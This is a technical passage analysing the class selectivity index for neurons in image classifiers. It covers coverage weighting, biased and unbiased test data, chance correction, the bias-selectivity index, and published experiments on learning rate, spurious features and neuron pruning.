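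Barsbey and colleagues used a graded measure for a related problem, how compressible a layer's activations are. They noted that some activation functions never produce a zero, so instead of counting zeros, they measured how well a small share of the activations, such as the largest tenth, approximates all of them. If one neuron in ten has an activation of 10 and the other nine have 0.1, no activation is zero, but the layer scores 0.97 out of 1. They did not make a similar change to the coverage factor.

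The definition of "active" is even less clear in networks with negative activations. Suppose a GELU neuron has an activation of 1.0 for 60% of cats and −0.1 for the other cats, and its mean activation for other classes is 0.14. Its mean for cats is 0.56, so the unweighted index is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.6. If "active" means above zero, coverage is 0.6 and the weighted score is 0.36. If it means different from zero, coverage is 1 and the weighted score is 0.6. Barsbey and colleagues also applied the index to a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that uses GELU, so the definition could affect that result.

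### False alarms and the choice of class

Coverage depends only on the preferred class, so weighting by it does not correct for strong responses to other classes. Suppose a neuron in an ImageNet network has an activation of 1 for every picture of its preferred class, 3 for 1% of all other pictures, and 0 for the rest. Then μ_rest is 0.03, the index is 0.94 and coverage is complete, so the weighted score is also 0.94. But with 50 test pictures per class, about 500 pictures from other classes activate the neuron more strongly than any picture from its preferred class.

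Something like this may happen in AlexNet. Gale and colleagues found a unit with an index of 0.93. The 100 pictures it responded to most strongly included at most one from any class. They don't report its coverage, but even full coverage would be compatible with that result.

The formula can also choose a class with low coverage when another class would score higher, because it selects the preferred class by mean activation before applying coverage. For example, in a network with ten classes, a neuron might have an activation of 20 for 10% of cats, 1.8 for every dog, and zero for every other input. Its mean is 2.0 for cats and 1.8 for dogs, so cats are the preferred class. The unweighted index is 0.82, coverage is 0.1, and the weighted score is 0.08. If the activation for those cats were 17 instead of 20, their mean would be 1.7, dogs would become the preferred class, and the weighted score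 would jump to 0.81. Computing the weighted score for every class and keeping the highest would prevent this jump, because dogs would already score 0.78 in the first case.

### Neurons that detect part of a class

Low coverage isn't always a defect. A neuron that responds to every white cat and nothing else detects white cats perfectly, but if one cat in ten is white, its weighted score is 0.1, half that of neuron C, which responds to everything. Ten such neurons, each covering a different tenth of the cats, would together identify every cat without error, and their average score would still be 0.1.

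How much coverage weighting lowers a neuron's score depends on how the classes are defined. ImageNet has separate classes for school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. Gale and colleagues merged these into one class for their analysis, with 100 pictures of each. A perfect detector of school buses would score 1 with the original labels and 0.33 with the merged ones, even though its activations would be the same.

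The ten-cat neuron might detect some rare kind of cat, or it might respond to ten pictures for no meaningful reason. Its coverage is 0.01 either way, and only looking at the ten pictures could help tell these cases apart. A neuron that needs two features at once, such as the shape of a seven and the colour green, also loses coverage when those features appear separately in the test data.

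## Why the choice of test data matters

A neuron's score depends on the images that a researcher runs through the network. Papers often describe suitable test data as "unbiased", which can mean either that the images were not used in training or that the spurious feature is statistically independent of the class. A test set can have either property without the other, and each protects against a different error.

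### Images that played no part in training

Morcos and colleagues computed their class means on test images, as did Leavitt and Morcos, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Using images the network wasn't trained on guards against the effects of memorisation, in which a network learns individual training pictures instead of what they have in common. Suppose a network has memorised 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of cats, and one of its neurons responds only to those 500. On the training images, the neuron scores 1 on the unweighted index and 0.1 with coverage weighting. On new images it never responds, so it scores 0 on both.

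New images don't guard against spurious features if they come from the same source as the training images. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of frogs, which are often photographed in swamps. If a researcher splits one collection of photographs at random, swamps will appear behind the test frogs about as often as behind the training frogs, so a network that recognises swamps will do well on both sets.

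Testing on a random split can hide a large weakness in a network, as accuracy figures in *Learning from Failure* (2020) show. Nam, Cha and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits, 99% of which had the usual colour for their class. On test images where every digit appeared equally often in every colour, the network got 50.3% right. It correctly classified almost all the digits in their usual colour but only 44.8% of the others. At those two rates, its accuracy would be about 99.4% on new images with the same mix of colours as the training set.

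### Images in which the spurious feature is independent of the class

The second meaning of "unbiased" concerns the relation between the class and the spurious feature. Barsbey and colleagues define their test data by the condition that the two are independent:

P(class and spurious feature) = P(class) × P(spurious feature).

For instance, if a tenth of test images are zeros and a tenth are red, a hundredth must be red zeros. Nam and colleagues meet this condition by including the same number of images for every combination of class and spurious feature. They call an image bias-aligned if its spurious feature points to the correct class, and bias-conflicting if it doesn't. With ten digits and ten colours, a tenth of the images in their unbiased set are bias-aligned.

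Removing the spurious feature from the test data would be a different test. Bahng and colleagues require the feature to be as common in the test data as in training, so that only its relation to the class changes. If every test digit were grey, a neuron that responds to red and a neuron that responds only to red zeros would both be inactive and score 0, even though the second responds partly to the correct shape.

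An index meant to show whether a network has learned the core feature needs both properties. A researcher could make colour independent of the class in the training images by giving rare combinations more weight. But in the version of Colored MNIST that Barsbey and colleagues used, only about 17 of the roughly 6,000 training images of sevens are red. They trained each network until it classified every training image correctly, so it may have memorised those 17. Giving them as much weight as the 5,850 or so sevens in the usual colour would remove the advantage of colour but reward memorisation.

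### A colour neuron and a shape neuron

The effect on the index can be calculated for Colored MNIST. Suppose the usual colour for zeros is red, so that 97.5% of the training zeros are red. The remaining 2.5% of each digit's training images are divided evenly among the nine other colours, so about 0.28% (0.025 / 9) of the training images of every other digit are also red.

Take a neuron with an activation of 1 for anything red and 0 for anything else. Its mean for each digit is the share of that digit's images that are red. On new images with the same mix of colours as the training set, it scores

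CSI = (0.975 − 0.0028) / (0.975 + 0.0028) = 0.994.

A neuron that responds to the shape of a zero in any colour scores 1 on the same images. The difference of 0.006 is too small to distinguish this neuron from one that responds only to colour.

On the unbiased set, 10% of the images of every digit are red. The red neuron therefore has a mean of 0.1 for every class and scores 0, while the zero neuron still scores 1.

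The test set has to be close to balanced for this to work. If a share p of each class has its usual colour, the others are spread evenly, and there are C classes, the red neuron scores

CSI = (pC − 1) / (p(C − 2) + 1),

provided that p is at least 1/C. The table gives the results for ten classes.

| Share of each digit in its usual colour | CSI of the red neuron |
|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
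| 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.38 |
| 12% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.00 |

Cutting the share from 97.5% to 50% makes colour a much less reliable predictor of the digit, but the red neuron still scores 0.80. This is because the index compares zeros with the average of the other digits, and at 50% a zero is nine times as likely to be red as any other digit.

Nam and colleagues also use a test set with only bias-conflicting images. No zero in it is red, while a ninth of the images of each other digit are. The red neuron therefore has the same average response to each of the other nine digits, and its score is 0.06. That is low enough to show that the neuron isn't selective for any one digit. But the test set slightly overcorrects, because colour still carries some information about the class when a red digit can't be a zero.

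### The bias-selectivity index

A score of 0 on the unbiased set shows that the red neuron doesn't prefer any digit, but not what it responds to. A neuron that fires at random would also score close to 0, given enough images. Barsbey and colleagues therefore point out that researchers can compute a bias-selectivity index (BSI) if they have labels for the spurious feature. The BSI uses the same formula but groups the images by the spurious feature instead of by class. For coloured digits, μ_max is the neuron's mean for its preferred colour, and μ_rest is its average over the other colours.

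| Neuron | Test data | CSI | BSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Colours as in training | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Zero | Colours as in training | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Red | Unbiased | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Zero | Unbiased | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When the test data is coloured as in training, both neurons score almost 1 on both indices. On the unbiased set, the BSI reverses the CSI's ranking, giving the red neuron 1 and the zero neuron 0. The BSI therefore needs unbiased data as much as the CSI does, because on the training mix it would make a pure shape detector look like a colour detector.

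Whether an index is the CSI or the BSI depends on the task. CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs, has labels for hair colour and gender. Nam and colleagues train networks to recognise blond hair and treat gender as the spurious feature, while Barsbey and colleagues describe gender as the core feature and hair colour as the spurious one. Swapping these roles turns each neuron's CSI into its BSI.

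### Neurons that use both features

A neuron in a trained network can respond to a combination of the two features. For example, a neuron might be active only for red zeros. On the training mix of colours, it responds to 97.5% of zeros, so it scores 1 on the unweighted CSI and 0.975 with coverage weighting.

On the unbiased set, only a tenth of zeros are red. The neuron's mean is 0.1 for zeros and 0 for every other digit, so the unweighted CSI is still 1, the same as for a neuron that responds to zeros of any colour. But coverage drops to 0.1, and so does the weighted score. Without the coverage weighting, unbiased data would not have revealed that this neuron depends on colour.

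A weighted score of 0.1 could also come from a neuron that responds to an unusual way of writing zeros, in any colour. Coverage and BSI distinguish this handwriting neuron from the red-zero neuron. The red-zero neuron's coverage falls from 0.975 on the training mix to 0.1 on the unbiased set, while the handwriting neuron's coverage stays the same. On the unbiased set, the red-zero neuron has an unweighted BSI of 1 because it responds to no colour but red, while the handwriting neuron has a BSI of about 0.

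The weighted CSI is much less sensitive to colour when a neuron adds the two features together. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for a zero of another colour, 5 for a red digit of another shape, and 6 for a red zero. On the unbiased set, its mean is 1.5 for zeros and 0.5 for every other digit. It is active for every zero, so both the weighted and unweighted CSI are

(1.5 − 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

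This is five times the weighted score of the red-zero neuron, even though colour affects the activation five times as strongly as shape does. The strong response to colour shows up in the BSI, which is 5.0 / 5.2 = 0.96 because the neuron's mean activation is 5.1 for red images and 0.1 for other colours. A substantial CSI on unbiased data is therefore evidence that a neuron responds to the core feature, but it doesn't rule out a stronger response to the spurious one.

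### Chance and the largest mean

Picking the largest of many noisy means makes scores too high even on perfectly balanced data, as it did for the cell with no preferred orientation that Mazurek and colleagues simulated. Noise had much less effect on a cell with a real preference, raising its score only from 0.77 to 0.83. They warn that the problem has grown with newer imaging methods, which record every cell in view, whereas earlier experimenters often chose to record from cells that seemed selective. Studies of artificial networks have the same problem because they usually score every neuron in a layer.

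Their simulated cell had only a few directions to choose from, whereas an ImageNet neuron has 1,000 classes. Suppose a neuron responds with an activation of 1 to a random 5% of ImageNet's validation images, which include 50 of each class. On average, 2.5 images per class activate it. But with 1,000 classes, some will have more by luck, and the luckiest will usually have 8 or 9. With 8 hits, μ_max is 8 / 50 = 0.16 and μ_rest is about 0.05, so

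CSI = (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.16 + 0.05) = 0.52.

With 9 hits the score is 0.57, so a typical value is about 0.55, which would normally suggest a more than threefold preference. Coverage is only 0.16 or 0.18, so the weighted score is 0.08 or 0.10.

The size of the error depends on how often the neuron is active. The table shows typical results for neurons that respond at random to different shares of the same images.

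| Images that activate the neuron | Average hits per class | Hits in the luckiest class | CSI | Coverage-weighted CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8 or 9 | about 0.55 | about 0.09 |
| 50% | 25 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Coverage weighting greatly reduces the error for rarely active neurons, but reduces it only slightly for the neuron that responds to half the images. Of the three neurons, that one has the lowest unweighted score and the highest weighted score.

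Having more images per class or fewer classes lowers the selectivity score that a neuron would get by chance. On CIFAR-10's test set, which has ten classes of 1,000 images each, a neuron that responds at random to 5% of images would typically score about 0.11, or less than 0.01 with coverage weighting.

Small batches make the error much worse. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) computes the index on each minibatch, the group of images that the network processes in one training step, to influence training, but uses the whole test set for analysis. A batch of 256 ImageNet images, the size that *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* used for training, contains only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most with a single image. If one such image activates the random neuron, its class has a mean of 1, and the neuron scores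 about 0.9.

The order of averaging and choosing the largest class mean also matters. Zhang and colleagues processed ImageNet's validation set in batches of 1,024, which is about one image per class if the images are shuffled. They averaged each class mean over all the batches before finding the largest, so their preferred classes are based on far more images than a single batch contains. If they had found the largest mean in each batch and then averaged the scores, the error from having so few images per class in a batch would have remained.

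### Correcting for chance

One correction is to compare each score with a baseline from shuffled labels. The researcher keeps the neuron's activations but assigns the class labels to the images at random, then finds the class with the largest mean activation and recomputes the index. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores the neuron would get if its activations were unrelated to class. The random 5% neuron would score about 0.55 with either real or shuffled labels. A neuron that responds to 80% of the images in one class and 5% of the rest would score 0.88 with the real labels but only about 0.55 with shuffled ones.

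Chance scores vary with how often a neuron is active, as the table shows, so each neuron needs its own baseline. Testing many neurons can also produce false positives. If a researcher counts a neuron as selective when its score is higher than 95% of its shuffled scores, about 100 neurons in a layer of 2,000 would pass even if all of them fired at random.

The other correction is to choose the preferred class on one half of the images and compute the score on the other half. A class that ranked first by chance in the first half has no advantage in the second. For the random 5% neuron on ImageNet, each half has 25 images per class, so the chosen class averages 1.25 hits in the second half, like any other class.

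The result can be negative, because the chosen class may have a lower mean than the rest in the second half. The unweighted score of the random neuron would average about −0.2 instead of 0. More than a quarter of the time, the chosen class has no hits in the second half, which gives a score of −1, and luck in the other direction can't raise the score by as much. The coverage-weighted score would average about 0.01, because a class with no hits has a coverage of 0 and so scores 0 instead of −1.

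When the data is split, a neuron with a real but weak preference may get the wrong preferred class in the first half, and its score will then be too low. Exchanging the halves and averaging the two results makes fuller use of the images but doesn't remove this problem.

Neither correction removes the effect of a spurious feature. On the training mix of colours, the red neuron responds most strongly to zeros in both halves of the data and scores far above its shuffled baseline. This response isn't due to chance, because zeros in those images are red.

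Shuffling is still useful on unbiased data. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) gives each test image a random colour, so the number of red images varies slightly from digit to digit. With about 1,000 images per digit, the red neuron would typically score about 0.08 instead of 0, and its shuffled baseline would be about the same.

### Unequal classes and groups

Small classes have noisier means, so they are more likely to become a neuron's preferred class by luck. If a neuron responds at random to 5% of images, there is a 9% chance that it responds to at least two images in a class of ten, which gives that class a mean of 0.2 or more. A class with 1,000 images has practically no chance of reaching that mean. In a dataset with many rare classes, the neurons with the highest selectivity scores may therefore all seem to prefer rare classes. Shuffling the labels reproduces this effect as long as the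 classes keep their sizes.

The balance between groups within a class matters as well. CelebA's test images are not balanced, and Nam and colleagues dealt with this by measuring accuracy separately for each combination of class and spurious feature and averaging the results. The same method works for the index. Instead of averaging over all images of a class, the researcher averages over each group and then gives every group equal weight:

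balanced class mean = average of the neuron's means for each value of the spurious feature within the class.

For example, suppose 95% of the people with blond hair in a test set are women, compared with 50% of the others. A neuron that responds only to women has unbalanced class means of 0.95 and 0.5, so it scores 0.45 / 1.45 = 0.31 for blond hair. After balancing women and men within each class, both means are 0.5 and the score is 0. Coverage must be balanced too, or the larger group would still dominate it.

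Balancing can't make up for a lack of images. If a test set contains only 20 blond men, those 20 determine half of the balanced mean for blond hair, which makes the mean noisy. If it contains none, the balanced mean is undefined. Barsbey and colleagues kept CelebA's original split and judged accuracy by the group on which the network did worst. Worst-group accuracy is a sensible test of the network's answers, but it doesn't balance the class means. Without group weights, a CSI computed on that split includes some selectivity for the spurious feature.

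### When the spurious feature is unknown

Balancing also requires a label for the spurious feature on every image. Nam and colleagues built the Biased Action Recognition dataset without such labels. It covers six actions that each have a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing or underwater for diving. Workers sorted the photographs, and the test set contains only those without the typical setting. This prevents a neuron that responds to rock walls from scoring highly for climbing. However, the test set may contain new regularities. If many of its climbers are on ice, a neuron that responds to ice will look selective for climbing. The test set is also small, with 654 images, including only 42 of fishing.

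No one has a complete list of the spurious features in ordinary datasets such as ImageNet, and Barsbey and colleagues describe measuring spurious correlations in natural data as an open problem. A CSI computed on ImageNet's validation set shows that a neuron prefers a class in images like the training images, but not whether the neuron responds to the object or to something that usually appears with it.

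In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) estimated the missing labels with a second network. They trained it on CelebA for only one epoch, because they assumed that networks learn spurious features first, and used its predictions as labels for the spurious feature. They then used these labels to choose which neurons to remove from the original network, which raised its accuracy on unbiased data from 76.5% to 87.5%. The estimated labels were therefore informative, and a researcher could compute a BSI from them.

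This assumption doesn't always hold. When Nam and colleagues reversed the task, so that colour was the class and the digit's shape was the spurious feature, the network got 99.97% of the unbiased test images right. Colour was easier to learn, so the misleading shapes barely affected accuracy. A network trained on this task for one epoch would probably have learned colour, so a BSI based on its answers would have measured selectivity for the core feature.

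Spurious features in natural data may also be weaker and rarer than in datasets that researchers build to mislead a network. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared such benchmarks with COCO and COMPAS. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs in which men and skateboards tend to appear together, and COMPAS is a set of records from software that predicts reoffending. They counted a feature as biased if its presence changed the distribution of classes by more than a set threshold. At a low threshold, 8% of COCO's images and 15% of the COMPAS records had a biased feature, compared with 100% in the benchmarks. Many natural images are therefore neither bias-aligned nor bias-conflicting.

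A rare spurious feature can still produce a high unweighted score. If a certain photographer's watermark appears in 8% of a dataset's horse pictures and 0.1% of the pictures in every other class, a neuron that responds to the watermark scores 0.98 for horses without coverage weighting and 0.08 with it. The weighting lowers the score much less when the spurious feature is common. If 90% of horses and 10% of other subjects stand on grass, a neuron that responds to grass scores 0.80 without the weighting and 0.72 with it.

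## What the weighted index shows in networks trained on misleading data

Barsbey and colleagues worked mainly with datasets in which they knew the spurious feature, so they could compute the weighted CSI on test data where that feature no longer predicts the class. To test whether the learning rate affects how much a network relies on misleading features, they trained the same networks at a range of learning rates and recorded the test accuracy and average weighted CSI each time.

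### Datasets, networks and training

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Bias-conflicting training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Colour of the digit | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Right digit, which is brighter | 2.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 picture | MNIST digit beside it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of damage to the image, such as noise | 10% |
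| Moon-star | Moon or star shape | Quadrant of the image | 10% |
| Parity | Long string of bits | Short string of bits | 10% |
| CelebA | Gender | Hair colour | Original split |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | Original split |

Each example in the parity dataset contains a long string and a short string of ones and zeros instead of a picture. The class depends on whether the long string has an odd or even number of ones. In 90% of the training examples, the short string gives the same answer and is easier to learn from.

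The networks included fully connected ones, a small convolutional network similar to VGG11, and the residual networks ResNet18, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet-101-2. For CelebA and Waterbirds, Barsbey and colleagues used a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They trained most of the other networks at a constant learning rate until the network classified every training example correctly, so the networks they compared did equally well on the training data and differed only in how they had learned to do so.

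Each result is an average over at least three runs with different random seeds. The researchers stopped raising the learning rate when training failed or test accuracy fell by more than 25%, so their findings apply only to learning rates below that point. They measured the CSI in the layer just before the output and averaged it over the layer's neurons.

### The index and accuracy at different learning rates

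In most of the experiments, the average weighted CSI and the accuracy on unbiased test data both rose with the learning rate. The supplement gives the lowest and highest values of each, and the table shows a selection.

| Dataset | Network | Average weighted CSI | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.38–0.63 | 68–92% |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.24–0.38 | 73–76% |
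| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.15–0.39 | 42–96% |
| Double MNIST | Fully connected | 0.22–0.49 | 69–72% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.23–0.37 | 26–48% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.11–0.14 | 35.2–35.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.27–0.39 | 35–48% |
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.03–0.15 | 55–86% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 0.12–0.31 | 41–48% (worst group) |

A network's lowest CSI and lowest accuracy may come from different learning rates. On Colored MNIST, for example, ResNet18's lowest CSI was 0.38 and its lowest accuracy was 68%. The published curves show the general trend, but Barsbey and colleagues rescaled each curve to fill its plot, so a tiny change can look as large as a big one.

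ResNet18's neurons had an average weighted score of 0.63. A neuron's weighted score can't exceed its coverage, so the neurons were active, on average, for at least 63% of the images in their preferred class. A neuron that responds to a digit only when the digit is one particular colour can't score above 0.1 on the unbiased images. For the average to reach 0.63, such neurons can make up at most 41% of the layer.

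The fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR is the weakest case. Its accuracy varied by only 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 of the 10,000 test images, well within chance variation. Its CSI still rose by about a quarter, from 0.108 to 0.136. Because fully connected networks did poorly on this dataset, Barsbey and colleagues made the task easier by raising the share of bias-conflicting training images from 10% to 25%. They also used a narrower range of learning rates than in the other experiments, with the highest ten times the lowest, compared with 250 times for ResNet18.

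On CelebA, the CSI more than doubled, but even the best worst-group accuracy was below 50%, which is chance level for two classes. CelebA's test images are not balanced either, so some of the measured selectivity for gender may be selectivity for hair colour. Barsbey and colleagues report similar trends on Waterbirds.

They also found that the CSI rose with the learning rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have no deliberately added spurious feature. On the two CIFAR datasets, they used a second network to separate the background from the object, and found that networks trained at higher rates relied less on the background. This lower reliance is better evidence of a shift towards core features than the CSI is, because the background can still predict the class in these test sets.

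CSI scores are hard to compare across networks, even on the same data. On Double MNIST, the fully connected network reached a CSI of 0.49, but its accuracy was never above 72.5% at any learning rate. ResNet50 reached 96% accuracy, but its CSI was never above 0.39. The fully connected network at its highest CSI was therefore far less accurate than ResNet50 at its best, despite having the higher CSI, regardless of which CSI and accuracy values occurred together.

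### A check against the pixels

In Double MNIST the core and spurious features occupy different pixels, so an attribution method can estimate how much each digit contributes to the network's answer. Barsbey and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline image, such as a black one, and gradually changes it into the real image. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The attribution of pixel i is

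(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the image, x′ the baseline, f the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. If the output were simply three times the left pixel plus the right pixel, and both changed from 0 to 1, their attributions would be 3 and 1. The left pixel would have 75% of the total.

Across five networks, the share of attribution on the core digit followed the same pattern as the average CSI as the learning rate changed. Barsbey and colleagues take this as confirmation that the CSI usefully measures how much a network uses core features.

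The agreement supports that reading because the two measures work very differently. One is based on the effect of pixels on the output, and the other on average activations in a hidden layer. However, the agreement concerns trends within each network. Any quantity that rises with the learning rate would show the same agreement, including some unrelated to core features. Agreement across other kinds of training would be more convincing.

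### Following neurons through training

An average can rise because the same neurons become more selective or because neurons switch from the spurious feature to the core one. To look at individual neurons, Barsbey and colleagues trained two ResNet18 networks on Colored MNIST, one at a learning rate of 0.001 and the other at 0.1. At several points in training, they subtracted each neuron's BSI, its selectivity for colour, from its CSI. They called a neuron class-dominant if the result was positive and bias-dominant otherwise. They then counted how many neurons of each type were still that type when training ended.

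At the high learning rate, nearly all, and often all, of the neurons that were class-dominant after about the tenth training step stayed class-dominant. Bias-dominant neurons were much less stable. This suggests that training at a high rate repeatedly disrupts neurons that respond to colour but not those that respond to shape.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many neurons were class-dominant at the end. If 90% of all neurons end up class-dominant, about 90% of a group chosen at random will too. The supplement gives final shares of 55.4% and 85.9% for the two networks but doesn't make clear which share belongs to which network. If the shares follow the order in which the supplement mentions the networks, the 55.4% belongs to the one with the high learning rate.

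The accompanying plot suggests the opposite. Its axis extends down to about 0.2 for the high rate but only to about 0.6 for the low rate. If 85.9% of neurons in the high-rate network were class-dominant at the end, only 14.1% were bias-dominant, which fits with few bias-dominant neurons staying that way. If the final share were 55.4% instead, a survival rate near 0.2 would be surprisingly low. The 85.9% therefore probably belongs to the high learning rate, although the paper is unclear on this. On that reading, the near-perfect survival of class-dominant neurons is about 14 percentage points above chance, rather than about 45.

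The classification is also coarse. A neuron with a CSI of 0.05 and a BSI of 0.04 counts as class-dominant, just like one with scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Why a large learning rate might help

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network tends to rely on the spurious feature, so it classifies bias-aligned images correctly and bias-conflicting ones wrongly. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which increases the size of the network's outputs and makes its mistakes more confident. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, penalises confident mistakes heavily.

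With two classes, the loss for one image is ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the output for the correct class minus the output for the wrong one. Suppose 2.5% of images are bias-conflicting, with d = −2, and the rest are bias-aligned, with d = 2. The bias-conflicting images then produce about 30% of the total loss. If all the outputs triple, d becomes −6 and 6, and their share rises to about 98%. Training then changes the weights almost entirely in response to the few images on which the spurious feature fails.

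In ResNet18, the peak share of the training loss from bias-conflicting images correlated strongly with final accuracy on unbiased data. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate could affect both. Barsbey and colleagues describe their work as far from a complete account.

*On the Role of Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) offers another explanation for the gain in robustness. Networks usually learn from small random batches of images, which favours some solutions over others even when the loss contains no explicit penalty. The paper attributes the gain to this effect, which grows with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Gradient descent on the whole dataset at once didn't bring the same benefit. If confident mistakes were enough to produce the gain, they might be expected to produce it there too, since outputs can also grow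 without small batches.

### Does a higher average mean more use of core features?

Barsbey and colleagues use the average CSI as their measure of "core feature utilization". If it does measure this, then among networks with the same architecture and training data, those with a higher CSI should usually do better on unbiased images. The learning-rate experiments mostly fit this prediction, but the experiments that changed other parts of ResNet18's training fit it less well.

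Two of the changes were L1 and L2 regularisation, which discourage large weights by adding a penalty to the training loss, based on the weights' absolute values for L1 and their squares for L2. Another was adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which looks for solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. The table shows the highest CSI and the highest accuracy for each method, and again the two may not come from the same setting.

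| Dataset | What varied | Highest average CSI | Highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Learning rate | 0.64 | 92.2% |
| Colored MNIST | L1 regularisation | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Colored MNIST | L2 regularisation | 0.87 | 89.7% |
| Colored MNIST | L2 at a high learning rate | 0.85 | 94.3% |
| Double MNIST | Learning rate | 0.63 | 96.4% |
| Double MNIST | L2 regularisation | 0.90 | 97.1% |
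| Double MNIST | Batch size | 0.47 | 96.6% |
| Double MNIST | ASAM | 0.49 | 95.8% |

These limits allow some firm comparisons even without matched pairs. On Colored MNIST, the network trained with the L2 setting that gave a CSI of 0.87 had an accuracy of at most 89.7% on unbiased images. The network trained with the learning rate that gave 92.2% accuracy had a CSI of at most 0.64, so it was more accurate despite its much lower CSI.

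The difference in accuracy is larger on Double MNIST. When the researchers varied the learning rate, accuracy was as low as 88.1%, but the CSI was never below 0.53. When they varied the batch size, accuracy reached 96.6%, but the CSI never exceeded 0.47. With ASAM, accuracy varied by ten percentage points while the CSI stayed between 0.47 and 0.49.

Regularisation may raise the CSI partly by removing weak background responses. Lowering all of a neuron's class means by the same amount raises its CSI without changing the differences between them. The weighted score rises just as much if the neuron remains active for its whole preferred class. A layer can therefore become more selective without containing more information about shape.

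On this evidence, the average CSI is a reasonable indicator of core features when only the learning rate changes, but a poor way to rank networks trained by different methods. Combining a high learning rate with L2 regularisation gave the best accuracy on both datasets, so regularisation doesn't generally harm robustness.

### Selective neurons and the output

A more basic problem is that the CSI doesn't depend on the output weights. Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron that responds to zeros of any colour and another that responds to anything red. On unbiased data their CSIs are 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. If the output for "zero" gives the red neuron ten times as much weight as the zero neuron, the network follows colour. Swapping the weights makes the network follow shape, but the average is still 0.5.

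Something similar happens in real networks. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares an ordinary network with an existing method that retrains only the last layer. On the worst group in Waterbirds, the ordinary network was 72.6% accurate and the retraining method 92.4%. On CelebA, the figures were 47.2% and 87.0%. Retraining the last layer doesn't change the activations before it, so every neuron in the layer that Barsbey and colleagues measured would keep the same CSI.

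### Choosing neurons by the network's mistakes

NeuronTune, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, looks for neurons that seem to contribute to mistakes. For each class, it compares a neuron's median activation on the images that the network gets wrong with its median on those it gets right:

δ = median for misclassified images − median for correctly classified images.

If δ is positive for any class, the method sets the neuron's output to zero. It then retrains the last layer without the removed neurons. It needs class labels but no labels for the spurious feature.

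For example, a network that relies on the background tends to misclassify water birds photographed on land. A neuron that responds to land activates strongly on those images and weakly on water birds photographed on water, so δ is positive. The neuron's CSI on balanced data is 0, and its BSI is 1.

The two approaches can give different results for a neuron that responds to both features. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 1 for a water bird, the core feature, and by 5 for a land background. Its median activation is 6 for the misclassified water birds on land and 1 for the correctly classified ones on water, so NeuronTune removes it. On balanced data, its mean activation is 3.5 for water birds and 2.5 for land birds, which gives it a CSI of 0.17.

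NeuronTune raised worst-group accuracy to 92.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA, where the class was hair colour and the spurious feature was gender. To see how much of the gain came from removing neurons, Zheng and colleagues also retrained the last layer with balanced classes but without removing any, which gave only 82.7% and 53.9%. When they identified the neurons to remove using training images instead of separate validation images, accuracy was only 78.0% and 58.5%.

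In a version of the method that used validation images for retraining, removing the neurons gave 87.3% on CelebA. Reducing their activations to a fifth gave only 71.5%, about the same as leaving them unchanged (73.0%), probably because the retrained last layer can compensate for weaker activations with larger weights but can't recover an activation of zero.

### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

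De Moura Matos and colleagues remove neurons throughout the network and leave the remaining weights unchanged. Their method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction, gives each neuron or feature map an adjustable number and removes those whose number is negative at the end of the search.

The search minimises a loss with two parts. The first measures classification errors and gives more weight to bias-conflicting images. The second measures how much information about the spurious feature remains in the last hidden layer. An extra classifier estimates this by predicting the spurious feature from the layer's activations. The method therefore needs labels for the spurious feature, or estimates of them such as those from the second network described earlier.

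On a version of MNIST in which the background colour matched the digit's class in 99% of training images, the selected subnetwork classified 96.1% of unbiased test images correctly, compared with 88.9% for the full network. Most of the benefit came from giving extra weight to errors on training images whose colour did not match their digit. Accuracy fell to 91.1% without this weighting, but only to 96.0% without the part of the loss that measures how much the neurons reveal about colour.

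This search evaluates neurons together, whereas the CSI and BSI score each one separately. If two neurons carry the same information about shape, both can have a high CSI, but the network may need only one. On CelebA with labels for the spurious feature, the method removed about 68% of the network's parameters and raised accuracy on unbiased data from 76.5% to 89.7%.

The subnetwork helped less when bias-conflicting images were very rare. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.4% when 5% of training images were bias-conflicting, but accuracy stayed at about 22% when only 0.5% were bias-conflicting. Removing neurons can't help if the full network contains no subnetwork that recognises the objects without relying on the type of damage.

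## How the index compares with other measures of selectivity

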